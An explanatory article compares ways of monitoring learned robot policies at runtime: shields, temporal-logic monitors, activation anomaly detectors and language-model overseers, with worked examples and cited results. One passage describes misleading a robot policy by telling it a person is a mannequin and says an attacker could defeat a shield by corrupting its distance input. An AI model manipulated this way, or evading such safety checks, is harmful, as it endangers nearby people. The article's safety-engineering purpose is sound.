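# What language-model overseers add to shields, runtime verification and anomaly detection on activations

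## What are the four ways of watching a learned policy while it runs?

A learned policy is a program that turns observations into actions and gets its behaviour from training rather than hand-written instructions. Examples include robot controllers and chess engines, most of which are now neural networks. Engineers can't check such a program for mistakes by reading its rules, because nobody wrote them, so they often run a second system to watch it. This is called runtime monitoring, and it takes several forms. A shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions. A formal monitor checks the run against a rule written in logic. An anomaly detector learns the normal pattern of the network's internal numbers and scores departures from it. A language-model overseer, the newest form, judges the policy's behaviour in words, in some designs from a translation of those internal numbers. What language models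 add to the older methods, and what new errors they introduce, is still largely an open question.

### What there is to watch

*Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up that fits many robot policies. At each step the policy receives an observation, which consists of camera images, readings of the robot's own position and an instruction in plain language. It returns an action, usually a chunk of motor commands for the next several steps. To compute the action, the policy passes the observation through a stack of layers, each of which adds a correction to the list of numbers it receives from the layer below: $z^{i+1} = z^i + f^i(z^i)$, where $z^i$ is the list at layer $i$ and $f^i$ is that layer's computation. These lists are the policy's activations, or internal state. The policy in the paper's experiments, $\pi_{0.5}$, is a vision-language-action model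 (VLA), a robot policy built on a model that already handles images and text.

An overseer can monitor this chain at the input, the activations or the output. Activations are attractive because the policy already computes them and they may show a problem before the arm does anything visibly odd. But they are unlabeled, so no entry in the list is marked "distance to the person".

### Why testing beforehand leaves a gap

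It takes many tests to show that a policy rarely fails, which limits testing as an alternative to watching the policy while it runs. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), if a robot succeeds in 20 trials out of 20, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is above 83.2%, so it could still fail about one time in six. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives a formula for the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 90% confidence after $N$ runs without a failure. That rate is about $1 - 0.1^{1/N}$, so it takes around 45 clean runs to bring it down to 5%.

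These bounds hold only for conditions like those of the trials. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy meets in use and those used for training or calibration, and VLAs have handled such shifts badly. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) altered camera angles, starting positions, lighting and other details of a standard set of simulated tasks, and success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. Newer policies do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% success in the original setting and 87.8% over all the altered ones, but only 60.9% when the camera moves. A shift does not always cause failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) changed the dimensions of the boxes that a simulated robot had to close, and the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, compared with 91% for familiar boxes.

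A mathematical proof in advance would close the gap if one were available. One family of proofs needs a simplified, finite-state model of the environment, and the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls the assumption that such a model is faithful "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". Agia thinks more training data will not remove the need to watch a policy while it runs, because a robot in an ordinary home or shop will eventually meet something that leads it into error, and the shift that causes the error may be too small for anyone to notice.

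### A cup of water

A robot arm that hands a person a cup of water must slow down near the person and keep its gripper out of the water. The second requirement comes from *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which describes a robot that puts its gripper inside a cup of water meant for a guest. The robot's policy had learned several ways to pick up a cup, by the handle or by the rim with a finger inside. Neither grasp is a malfunction, but the second is wrong when the water is for a guest.

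Suppose the arm approaches too fast, with a gripper finger in the water. A shield with a speed rule and a model of how the arm and the person can move replaces the command with a slower one before it reaches the motors. It does nothing about the finger unless its designers included the water in the model. A formal monitor checks a written rule, such as "whenever a person is within half a metre, the speed stays below the limit", and reports violations. It can also check a rule about the gripper if a sensor reports whether the gripper is in the water.

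An anomaly detector raises its score if the activations differ from those of past successful handovers. If all those handovers used the handle, the score would rise when the gripper puts a finger inside the cup. But the score does not show what is unusual, and a new tablecloth might raise it just as much. A language-model overseer might receive the translation "gripper closes on the rim, one finger inside the cup, person reaching" and conclude that the guest will not want to drink from the cup, although nobody wrote a rule about hygiene. If the translation is only "gripper closes on the cup", the overseer has no reason to object.

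### The four side by side

The faster an overseer is, the more harm it can prevent. An arm that takes 20 commands a second leaves 50 milliseconds (ms) between commands. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a shield-like filter for VLAs that just fits in that interval. It takes 49 ms per step, of which 11 ms go to the safety calculation and most of the rest to locating obstacles in the camera image. *GARV* (2026) reports average call times below 1 ms for a formal monitor on short robot plans, excluding the time needed to produce the sequence of events that the monitor reads. On one policy and one type of graphics card, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured 0.17 ms for an anomaly detector on activations and 550 ms for Robometer, a vision-language model (VLM) that estimates a robot's progress from video.

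Language models that write out their answers take longer. The system of Wu and colleagues takes 3.7 seconds per decision, and Agia reports that GPT-4o takes an average of 14 seconds to answer a question about a video, long enough for 280 commands. Both figures come from models released in 2024. Newer models may well be faster, but they would need to be many times faster to reach 50 ms. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) therefore computes a fast anomaly score, ready within a single time step, before the slower reasoning.

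No experiment seems to have run all four kinds of overseer on the same policy, so the speeds in the table come from different machines and tasks. They show orders of magnitude rather than a ranking.

| | Shield | Formal monitor | Anomaly detector | Language-model overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The state of the environment and the proposed action | Signals or true-or-false propositions over the run so far | The policy's activations | A translation of the activations; in other designs, video or the policy's outputs |
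| Where "wrong" comes from | A safety rule and a model of the environment | A written specification | Recordings of normal runs | Instructions in words, plus whatever the model learned in training |
| What it outputs | A safe action, or a list of safe actions | Satisfied, violated or not yet decided | A score, with an alarm above a threshold | A judgment in words, or a choice between plans |
| Can it intervene? | Yes, that is its purpose | Only by triggering a stop or a fallback | Only by triggering a stop or a fallback | By triggering a stop, or by choosing a plan if there is time |
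| Speed | 11 ms, or 49 ms with perception | Under 1 ms per call | 0.17 ms | 3.7 seconds per decision |
| Guarantee | Safety, absolute or up to a set probability, if the model is right | A correct verdict on the rule, if the propositions are right | A limit on false alarms, if use resembles calibration | None built in |

The "if" clauses in the last row are important conditions. A shield can sit before the policy and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after it and overwrite unsafe choices. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes both arrangements. In both, the shield's guarantee is relative to the model engineers compute it from, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues stress in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If the model lacks some fact that matters for safety, the shield cannot act on it. An adequate model is harder to build when the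 system relies on cameras and objects move. The shield in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) estimates a hazard's position from images. It cut collisions from 65.62% to 27.27%, a large reduction that still leaves many collisions.

A formal monitor checks its rule exactly, but its results are only as reliable as the propositions that go into it. Timing also matters, and *mstlo* (2026), a tool for checking rules about continuous signals, can return a verdict before the rule's whole time window has passed.

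The limit on an anomaly detector's false alarms is statistical. Agia sets the alarm threshold so that 95% of successful calibration runs stay below it, and new successful runs of the same sort should then trigger a false alarm at most about 5% of the time. Agia proves this for a score that measures how consistent the robot's actions are over time, but the method works for other scores too. The guarantee doesn't cover catching failures, since that would require examples of failure to calibrate on. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, add that such a guarantee does not necessarily hold when conditions change, which is when people most want an alarm.

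### How to score an overseer

Suppose an overseer scores every moment of a run and raises an alarm the first time the score passes a threshold $\delta$. In the notation of Bhardwaj and colleagues, $T_\delta$ is the time of that alarm, $H$ is the maximum permitted run length, and $Y$ is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Three measures follow.

- The detection rate, $P(T_\delta \le H \mid Y = 0)$, is the share of failed runs that raise an alarm.
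- The false-alarm rate, $P(T_\delta \le H \mid Y = 1)$, is the share of successful runs that do.
- The detection time, $E[T_\delta \mid Y = 0,\ T_\delta \le H]$, is the average time of the alarm in failed runs that raise one.

Detection time leaves out the failures that the overseer missed, so an overseer that catches only the early and obvious ones looks fast. The detection rate and false-alarm rate can also mislead if the reader doesn't know how often the policy fails. Suppose the arm spoils 10 handovers in 100, and the overseer catches 8 of them but also raises an alarm on 9 of the 90 good ones. More than half of its alarms are then false, even though its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is only 10%.

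A lower threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. For a single figure that does not depend on the threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A probe with a high AUROC can still raise too many warnings to be usable. Mahato and Ren covered part of the camera image of OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, with a black rectangle, and success fell from 57 runs in 100 to 17. They then tested a probe, a small model trained on labelled activations to predict one quantity, here whether failure was near. Within the failed runs, it distinguished the steps just before failure from the other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. But with the warning threshold set at the 95th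 percentile of scores from runs without the rectangle, the probe raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run when the rectangle was absent. The 0.972 is probably an overestimate, because the runs used to fit the probe and the runs used to test it began from the same starting positions.

### Viewing from outside and reading from inside

People use "language-model overseer" for two largely different arrangements. In external viewing, the language model watches video of the robot or reads the policy's outputs. In internal reading, a learned interface called the translator turns the policy's activations into tokens or text for the language model.

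Agia's monitor is a case of external viewing. The VLM gets a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and it answers "ok" or "failure". On a real robot that pushed a chair, GPT-4o caught 9 of 10 failures and raised no false alarms in 10 successes. But in a simulated task, when it got a single image instead of a video, it called every run a failure. The method uses nothing from inside the policy, so it works with any robot that has a camera on it, but it has no access to anything the camera does not show.

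The clearest case of internal reading comes from chess. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a small network to turn 1,024 activations from a late layer of a chess engine into 32 tokens that a language model can process alongside ordinary words. They also trained a version that received only text listing the engine's top moves with their probabilities and values. The version with access to the internal state earned higher rewards on all six tasks, which included commenting on games and judging puzzle difficulty, and its lead grew during training. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) similarly connects a chess network to a small general-purpose language model. The comparison by Harini and colleagues is good evidence that activations contain useful information that a summary of the outputs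 omits. It did not test oversight, because nobody asked the language model to catch the engine's mistakes.

Wu and colleagues' method falls between the two. Their language model reads internal states, but those of a world model, a separate network that predicts what would follow from each plan the policy proposes. The language model described the robot's behaviour correctly 82% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-4o looking at the actual images. Part of that lead must come from training, since Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their model, but not GPT-4o, on such descriptions.

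Results from external viewing therefore bear only indirectly on internal reading. If GPT-4o can detect from a video that a chair has stopped moving, that shows a language model can judge progress when it has a decent view of the scene, but not that a translator can supply an equally good view from activations. Similarly, a video model's failure to detect a finger slipping over the rim is only weak evidence against internal reading, since the policy's activations may encode the contact clearly. Errors in internal reading are also harder to check, because a person who doubts a verdict about a video can watch the video, but has only a list of unlabelled numbers to check a phrase like "one finger inside the cup" against.

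## What does a shield guarantee, and what must be known first?

Engineers must write a shield's safety rule and environment model before the robot starts work, because an algorithm uses them to compute which actions are safe in each situation. Of the overseers compared, only a shield can provide a proof that a given kind of harm will not happen. But the proof holds only under conditions that a robot relying on cameras can easily violate.

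### From a rule to a list of safe actions

The standard construction comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by Alshiekh and colleagues. It has five steps.

1. Engineers write a safety specification, usually in temporal logic, a notation for rules about what happens over time. It states that something bad never happens. Software converts it into an automaton, a simple machine that follows the run and enters an error state if the run breaks the rule.
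2. Engineers write an abstract model of the environment, which lists what can happen after each action and leaves out whatever has no bearing on the rule. The model may include events that never occur in reality, but it must not omit any that do.
3. Software combines the automaton and the model into a game between two players. The environment chooses what happens next, the system chooses an action, and the system loses if the run ever breaks the rule.
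4. An algorithm works backwards from the losing states. In each round it adds every state in which, whatever the system does, the environment has a reply that leads to a state already on the list. When a round adds nothing new, the states left over form the winning region, where the system can stay safe forever.
5. In each state of the winning region, the shield allows the actions that are certain to keep the run inside the region, and blocks the rest.

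The shield therefore acts well before the rule is broken. One of the paper's examples is a 100-litre water tank whose inlet valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must keep each new setting for three seconds. The shield keeps the valve from opening above 93 litres, a limit nobody specified, because the tank might overflow before the valve could close again. The game for this tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The backward search takes time proportional to the size of the game. The best current methods handle environments with billions of states, according to the 2025 overview by Könighofer and colleagues, but real applications may need far more.

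### A braking arm

Suppose a robot arm is $d$ cells from a person and moves towards them at speed $v$. At each step it can raise $v$ by 1, lower it by 1 or leave it unchanged, and then it moves $v$ cells. The rule is that $d$ must stay above 0. For now, the person stands still.

The arm's best escape is to brake at every step. It then moves $v-1$ cells, then $v-2$, and so on until it stops, which adds up to $v(v-1)/2$ cells. So the arm can stay safe exactly when

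$$d > \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

The backward search gives the same answer. Among states with speeds up to 3, the first round adds the three in which the arm hits the person on the next move even if it brakes: $d=1$ with $v=2$, $d=1$ with $v=3$, and $d=2$ with $v=3$. The second round adds $d=3$ with $v=3$, because braking from there leads to $d=1$ with $v=2$. The third round adds nothing.

Now take $d=4$ and $v=3$. The state is safe, since 4 is more than 3, but the arm has only one safe choice.

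| Action | New speed | New distance | Distance needed at the new speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2 | 2 | More than 1 | Still safe |
| Hold speed | 3 | 1 | More than 3 | No contact yet, but a collision is now unavoidable |
| Accelerate | 4 | 0 | More than 6 | Immediate collision |

The shield allows only braking. The second row shows why it has to look ahead. If the arm holds its speed, $d$ is still above 0 after the move, so a check of the current distance would detect the problem too late.

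A shield placed before the policy would give it a list with "brake" as the only entry. This works if the policy can accept such a list, and several common learning algorithms have versions that do. A shield placed after the policy would change the command to "brake" only if the policy chose "hold speed" or "accelerate". This suits a finished policy, which needs no changes to work with the shield. But when there are several safe substitutes, someone has to decide which one the shield should use. If the policy ranks its options, the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) use the safe command closest to the original, and say that picking the best substitute is still an open problem.

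Real people move, and if a person can walk towards an arm that cannot retreat, no state is safe, because the person can always walk into it. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) therefore uses an industrial robot standard's rule that the arm must stop completely before any contact. Under that rule, an arm at speed 3 needs 6 cells rather than 4 if the person can approach by one cell per step.

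Shields for real robot arms can apply such a rule without solving a game over every possible state. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a shield that plans a full braking manoeuvre to follow each intended move. The arm makes the move only if the shield can verify the move and the braking together. Otherwise it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed. The arm starts at rest and never moves without a verified way to stop, so it always has a braking manoeuvre available. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), which uses a shield of this type, adds that the arm runs at full speed unless the check finds a possible collision.

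Another common method for continuous motion is the control barrier function. It maps the system's state to a number that stays positive as long as the system can remain safe. In the grid example, the function could be $d - v(v-1)/2$. A filter changes the policy's commands just enough to keep the number positive. *Your Model Already Knows* cites two earlier filters of this kind for VLAs.

### Accepting some risk

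Sometimes no action is completely safe. A gust of wind could push a drone into a building from almost anywhere nearby, so a shield that assumes the worst would block every useful route. A probabilistic shield instead uses a model that assigns each outcome a probability. It allows an action if the most careful behaviour afterwards would keep the chance of reaching an unsafe state within the next $h$ steps at or below a limit $\varepsilon$.

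Könighofer and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the wind had a 5% chance of displacing a drone in each cell. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the drone learned to fly all the way around the buildings. With $\varepsilon$ at 3% or 5% over 20 steps, it learned to fly between them and learned faster than a drone with no shield.

The limit applies to each action, however, and not to the whole run. A policy may take a small permitted risk, get away with it, and take it again at the next step. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove how far this can go. If the shield blocks every action with a risk above $\lambda$, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps is at most

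$$1-(1-\lambda)^n.$$

If a robot arm takes 20 commands a second, limiting the risk to one in a thousand per command gives a bound of about 70% on the risk over a minute. The actual risk may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. The theorem also assumes that perception is perfect and that the system never reaches a state where the shield blocks every command.

A shield can compare each action with the safest one available, so that at least one action always passes. But the safest action may still be very dangerous, in which case the bound above no longer holds. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) uses a relative limit of this sort and saves computation by analysing only the states that the agent is about to reach. For example, while a service robot drives down a corridor, the shield can compute which turns will be safe at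 the end. This makes shielding feasible in large or changing environments. But the method has no upper limit on computing time, so the robot must be able to wait for a late answer, which an arm that needs a new command every 50 ms usually can't do.

The same experiments, on a two-player version of the game Snake, give a reason to keep the shield on after training. In most of them, agents trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than agents trained without one, because the shield had blocked the mistakes they would have learned from.

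### When the rule or the model changes during use

All of these shields need a rule and a model that somebody wrote in advance. Three studies from 2025 relax this requirement in different ways.

Corsi and colleagues let the safety rule change as a simulated robot drives through unknown territory and discovers obstacles. A 20-by-20 grid has $2^{400}$ possible arrangements of obstacles, too many to compute a shield for each. They compute one shield in advance for each cell that might be blocked, then combine the relevant ones as the robot finds obstacles. An action must pass all of them, but the robot could still reach a place where it can avoid one obstacle only by turning left and another only by turning right, so a second step removes such dead ends. Preparation took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Each update took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds,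 up to five times faster than recomputing the shield from scratch. That may still be too slow, since the robot takes a new command every 0.1 seconds. The proof also assumes that obstacles stand still, so it doesn't cover people moving around.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes how to repair a shield when its model turns out to be wrong. In one test, a pump in a mine must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, and the model assumes that the two never occur together. When they do, the original shield has no valid action. The new system detects the broken assumption, pauses the agent, weakens the assumption and computes a new shield. If no strategy can satisfy all the rules, it weakens the rules too, so that the pump has to run at high water only if there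 is no methane. In this test and a second one based on the video game Seaquest, the repaired shield complied in 100% of test runs, while shields built on the original assumptions complied in none.

Those scores measure compliance with the repaired rules, which are weaker than the original ones. More importantly for a robot, the repair starts only after the real world has stopped matching the model. That pause is probably acceptable for a mine pump, but not for an arm that is already too close to an obstacle to brake in time.

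An arm that never moves satisfies every rule against collisions. The third study, *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), addresses this weakness by also enforcing goals, such as "the robot eventually reaches the charging station". During use, operators can adjust how strongly the shield pushes towards the goal, add new goals, or remove actions that a broken motor has made impossible. The shield needs information about which states can follow which, but not how likely each one is.

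### What the proof covers

An absolute shield guarantees that a run never violates the specification, whatever the policy does, provided that the run starts in the winning region, the environment does only what the model allows, and the shield receives the true state at every step. A probabilistic shield guarantees only a limit on the risk of a violation. A camera-driven robot can fail in three ways without contradicting the guarantee.

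First, the model may be wrong. In the earlier example, the arm starts at $d=4$ and $v=3$. If its shield assumes the person stands still, the arm brakes and moves 2 cells, but the person also takes one step forward, so the distance is now 1 instead of 2. The arm brakes again, moves 1 cell and hits the person, although the shield calculated correctly from its model. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, any event outside the model counts as a win for the system, so the shield can do anything after that without violating the proof's conditions. Designers can add a fallback, such as an emergency stop, but the original guarantee doesn't cover it.

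Second, the specification may leave something out. The rule $d > 0$ does not cover a hot cup that tips over at a safe distance. The proof still holds if the cup tips, because the arm has not broken the rule.

Third, the shield may receive the wrong state. If the camera system reports $d=7$ when the true distance is 4, holding speed 3 looks safe but makes a collision unavoidable. I expect getting the correct state to be the hardest condition to meet, because the shield's proof then depends on another neural network that interprets the image.

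Scarbro and colleagues address the problem by having the perception network output a set of possible states instead of a single guess. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sizes the set so that it contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield then allows only actions that are safe in every state in the set. If the camera system outputs "4 or 7", the arm has to brake. This generally reduced failures in a simulated taxiing task, where a wheeled robot with a camera stood in for an aircraft. But when the researchers set the probability to 99% or more, the sets grew so large that the robot often had no permitted action, and it completed fewer runs than with an ordinary shield.

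The 95% also depends on how the images were collected. The researchers placed the robot at random, whereas a robot in use visits some positions far more often than others. They leave a guarantee for whole runs to future work. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, get around the change in positions by estimating, for each true state, how often the network gives each possible reading. Because the data are limited, they estimate a range for each error rate, and the shield allows an action only if it is likely enough to be safe under every combination of rates in those ranges. This gives a guarantee over a fixed number of steps, provided that the true error rates lie within the ranges, but new lighting could push them outside. The method was also too slow for the largest test models, and a faster version lacks the guarantee.

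### Why the policy's complexity doesn't matter

None of these conditions concerns the policy. The proof covers every sequence of actions that the shield allows, so it holds whether a ten-line program or a network with billions of parameters chooses among them. The computation needed to build a shield likewise depends on the rule and the environment model, not on the size of the network. Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that played Seaquest from screen images alone. They treated the agent as a black box, and it never broke the two rules about when its submarine must surface. However, their shield took the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator instead of interpreting images, so the experiment provides little evidence about a shield that depends on a camera.

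This independence is still the best argument for using a shield wherever engineers can write the rule and measure the state reliably. They can retrain the policy, or buy one whose workings are secret, without redoing the proof, as long as the rule and the environment model still apply. Instructions given to the policy also can't change the shield's rule. If someone tells a VLA that the person in front of it is only a mannequin and that it should hurry, the policy may well command a higher speed, but the shield's calculation uses only $d$ and $v$, so it still blocks the command. To get past the shield, an attacker would have to corrupt the distance measurement.

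## What can a formal monitor decide from a run in progress?

A formal monitor takes less preparation than a shield. Engineers write a rule but don't need a model of the environment, because the monitor checks only the run that actually happens. Computer scientists call this runtime verification. Software compiles the rule into an automaton, which reads the run one event at a time and outputs "true", "false" or "not yet known" after each one. A shield is in effect a monitor that also intervenes. For some useful rules, a formal monitor never outputs "true" or "false", and its outputs always depend on another system to work out what is happening in front of the robot.

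### Three possible verdicts

Rules in linear temporal logic (LTL) combine propositions with a few operators about time. "Always $p$" means that $p$ holds at every step, and "eventually $p$" means that it holds at some step. "$p$ until $q$" means that $q$ holds at some step and $p$ holds at every step before it.

LTL describes runs that never end, but a monitor has only the beginning of one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore define the verdict by looking at every way the run could continue:

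- true, if every continuation satisfies the rule;
- false, if no continuation does;
- not yet known, in all other cases.

A monitor for the rule "the gripper does not let go until the guest is holding the cup" needs only three states. The verdict is "not yet known" until the gripper lets go or the guest takes hold. It becomes permanently false if the gripper lets go first, and permanently true if the guest takes hold first.

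Software can build a monitor for any LTL rule from two automata, one that accepts runs that satisfy the rule and one that accepts runs that break it. In each, it marks the states from which an accepted run is still possible. The monitor follows both automata during the run. The rule is broken once the first automaton can no longer accept, and satisfied once the second no longer can. In the worst case the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rule, but on rules from real projects Bauer and colleagues got monitors with roughly as many states as the rule had symbols. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, used a proof assistant to check that three-valued verdicts of this kind agree with ordinary LTL.

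The monitor gives its verdict as early as the logic allows, but it has no model of how the arm brakes. For the rule "always, the distance is above 0", it therefore outputs "false" only on contact, even if the collision was already unavoidable before then.

### Rules that no finite run can settle

One violation refutes a rule that something must always hold. One handover confirms the rule "the robot eventually hands over the cup", but no amount of waiting refutes it, since the handover might still come later. Some rules can't be confirmed or refuted while the run is in progress. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the example of a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often. Whatever the drone has done so far, it could still go on to satisfy or violate this rule.

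More ordinary rules have the same problem. A monitor can't refute "Whenever the guest asks for water, the robot eventually brings it", because the water may still come, and can't confirm it, because the robot may ignore the next request. Bauer and colleagues call a rule monitorable if, however a run begins, a true or false verdict is still possible. They tried to build monitors for 97 LTL rules from a survey of real specifications, and 43 of the resulting monitors had only one state, which always outputs "not yet known". Other researchers define monitorability differently, and *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) treats it as a spectrum. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, show that a monitor can check part of a rule even when the rule is non-monitorable.

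For a robot, the practical solution is usually a deadline. A run can break the rule "Whenever the guest asks for water, the robot brings it within five minutes." Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, use deadlines throughout their monitors for seven robot policies in simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks. In their version of LTL, the run ends when the recording ends, so an "eventually" rule could fail only at the last frame. They therefore give the robot 100 frames, or 5 seconds, to satisfy such a rule. They also had to weaken "until", because otherwise a recording that stopped while the robot was still holding an object correctly would count as a violation.

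### Measuring the margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to continuous quantities such as speed and distance. It also adds a robustness score, which shows how close the robot came to breaking a rule, while a true-or-false verdict doesn't. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) sets out the most common version of this score. A positive score means the run satisfies the rule, a negative score means the run violates it, and zero is inconclusive. The size of the score gives the margin.

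Suppose the arm's speed limit near a person is 0.25 metres per second. The rule "whenever a person is within half a metre, the speed stays below the limit" then amounts to "always, the distance is above 0.5 or the speed is below 0.25". Each condition scores its own margin, "or" takes the higher of the two, and "always" takes the lowest value over time:

$$\rho = \min_t \max(d_t - 0.5,\ 0.25 - v_t).$$

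At one moment the distance is 0.4 and the speed is 0.2, which gives $\max(-0.1,\ 0.05) = +0.05$. The arm is close to the person but slow enough. A moment later the distance is the same but the speed is 0.3, which gives $\max(-0.1,\ -0.05) = -0.05$. The score for the run so far is the lower of the two values, $-0.05$, so the arm has broken the rule. Later moments can lower this score but not raise it. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) defines scores for unfinished runs more generally and gives an efficient way to compute them.

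The formula compares metres with metres per second, so the size of the score depends on the units. If the speed were in centimetres per second, the second moment would score $\max(-0.1,\ 25-30) = -0.1$, which reflects the distance instead of the speed. Engineers should therefore normalise the quantities first, for example by dividing each margin by its threshold. The two moments then score $+0.2$ and $-0.2$.

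### Where the propositions come from

All this assumes that the monitor receives correct propositions or measurements. Linking a proposition to the physical world is called grounding, and on a robot with cameras a learned perception system usually does it. The automaton applies the rule "if the gripper is contaminating the water, raise an alarm" without error, but deciding whether the gripper is contaminating the water is difficult.

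Huang and colleagues show how much work it takes to decide when one such word applies, even in a simulator. One of their rules forbids a robot that has touched raw food from touching clean things until someone has sanitised it. To decide what is contaminated, their software reads the simulator's full list of contacts and its labels for raw food. It marks the patch of surface where contact occurred, then passes the mark to anything clean that the patch touches for more than 20 frames (one second). "Sanitised" is always false, because the simulated robots have no way to wash.

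By this definition, a gripper that has touched nothing raw is clean, so the robot could rest a finger in a guest's water without breaking the rule. Engineers could instead define contamination as "a finger is below the surface of the water". A real robot would then have to find the surface of a clear liquid in a cup that its gripper partly hides. The monitor would also raise an alarm over water meant for a houseplant. It will apply whatever definition the engineers choose exactly as written, even in cases where that definition is wrong.

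Perfect simulator data also needs smoothing. A grasp can disappear from the contact readings for one frame even though the object stays in the gripper. Huang and colleagues ignore many changes shorter than 5 frames, because noise in their recordings lasted 1 or 2 frames and real stable periods lasted at least 7. They found no such gap for the length of a forbidden contact and simply chose a tolerance of one second. When they doubled it, agreement with human judgments fell from 100% to 75%.

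At the chosen settings, human reviewers confirmed all 81 violations that the monitors reported in recordings of human operators. They also confirmed all 19 cases they checked in which the monitors reported a rule as satisfied. This is strong evidence that the monitors rarely raise false alarms in simulation, but 19 cases are too few to show how often they miss violations. In the kitchen simulator, the share of runs with at least one violation rose from 12% on the simplest tasks to 60% on the longest. Some runs broke a rule while completing the task, and a success rate would not show those violations.

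On real hardware, the propositions would come from imperfect sensors, and small error rates add up over a run, as they do for a probabilistic shield. A detector that wrongly reports contact in one frame out of a thousand, independently in each frame, would cause a false alarm in most harmless one-minute runs. Requiring contact reports in five consecutive frames before raising an alarm would remove nearly all of these false alarms, but not those caused by a lasting error, such as a reflection that looks like a wet finger.

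*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works without a separate detector for each proposition. It counts a proposition as true when the current camera image is similar enough to a reference image. A pretrained vision network turns both images into lists of numbers, and the monitor compares the distance between them with a threshold. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real events detected and has a maximum of 1. The monitor scored 0.80 to 0.85 for simple rules in a simulated driving task, but only 0.593 when a simulated arm sorted blocks. On five recordings of real robots it averaged 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B. Qwen2-VL-2B is a small vision-language model from 2024, so its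 score is weak evidence of what current models could do.

The method works best when the relevant situations look different to the vision network, but a finger just above the water and one just in it may look almost the same. Its thresholds also come from labelled examples, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that calibrating a threshold on data doesn't give a formal guarantee. Calibration can provide a probability instead. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) estimates an STL score from images and aims to keep the estimate at or below the true score with a chosen probability, so that it seldom overstates the margin. The same limit applies if a language model supplies the propositions.

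### When recordings replace the rule

Some monitors use formal methods to compare the current run with a record of past behaviour rather than with a written rule. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) apply this to image classifiers in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. Many networks contain neurons that output either zero or a positive number, so at any moment each one is off or on. The researchers ran the training images through the network again and recorded one layer's on-off pattern for every image the network classified correctly. In use, the monitor raises a warning if a new image's pattern is not in the record for the class the network chose.

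An exact match is often too strict, so the monitor can also accept patterns that differ from a recorded one in a few neurons. If the record contains only 001 and the monitor allows one difference, it also accepts 101, 011 and 000. The table shows the results for a network that reads handwritten digits and gets 1.19% of them wrong. The last column is calculated from that error rate and the other figures.

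| Differences allowed | Images flagged | Flagged images that the network got wrong | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |

Allowing more differences makes each warning more likely to indicate an error, but the monitor then misses most errors. Even in the last row, the network was right about more than two thirds of the flagged images. Cheng and colleagues stress that every warning is genuine in the sense that the pattern really is outside the record, but this does not guarantee that the network is wrong about the image. Storing patterns this way also becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so in a large network the monitor can cover only some of the neurons.

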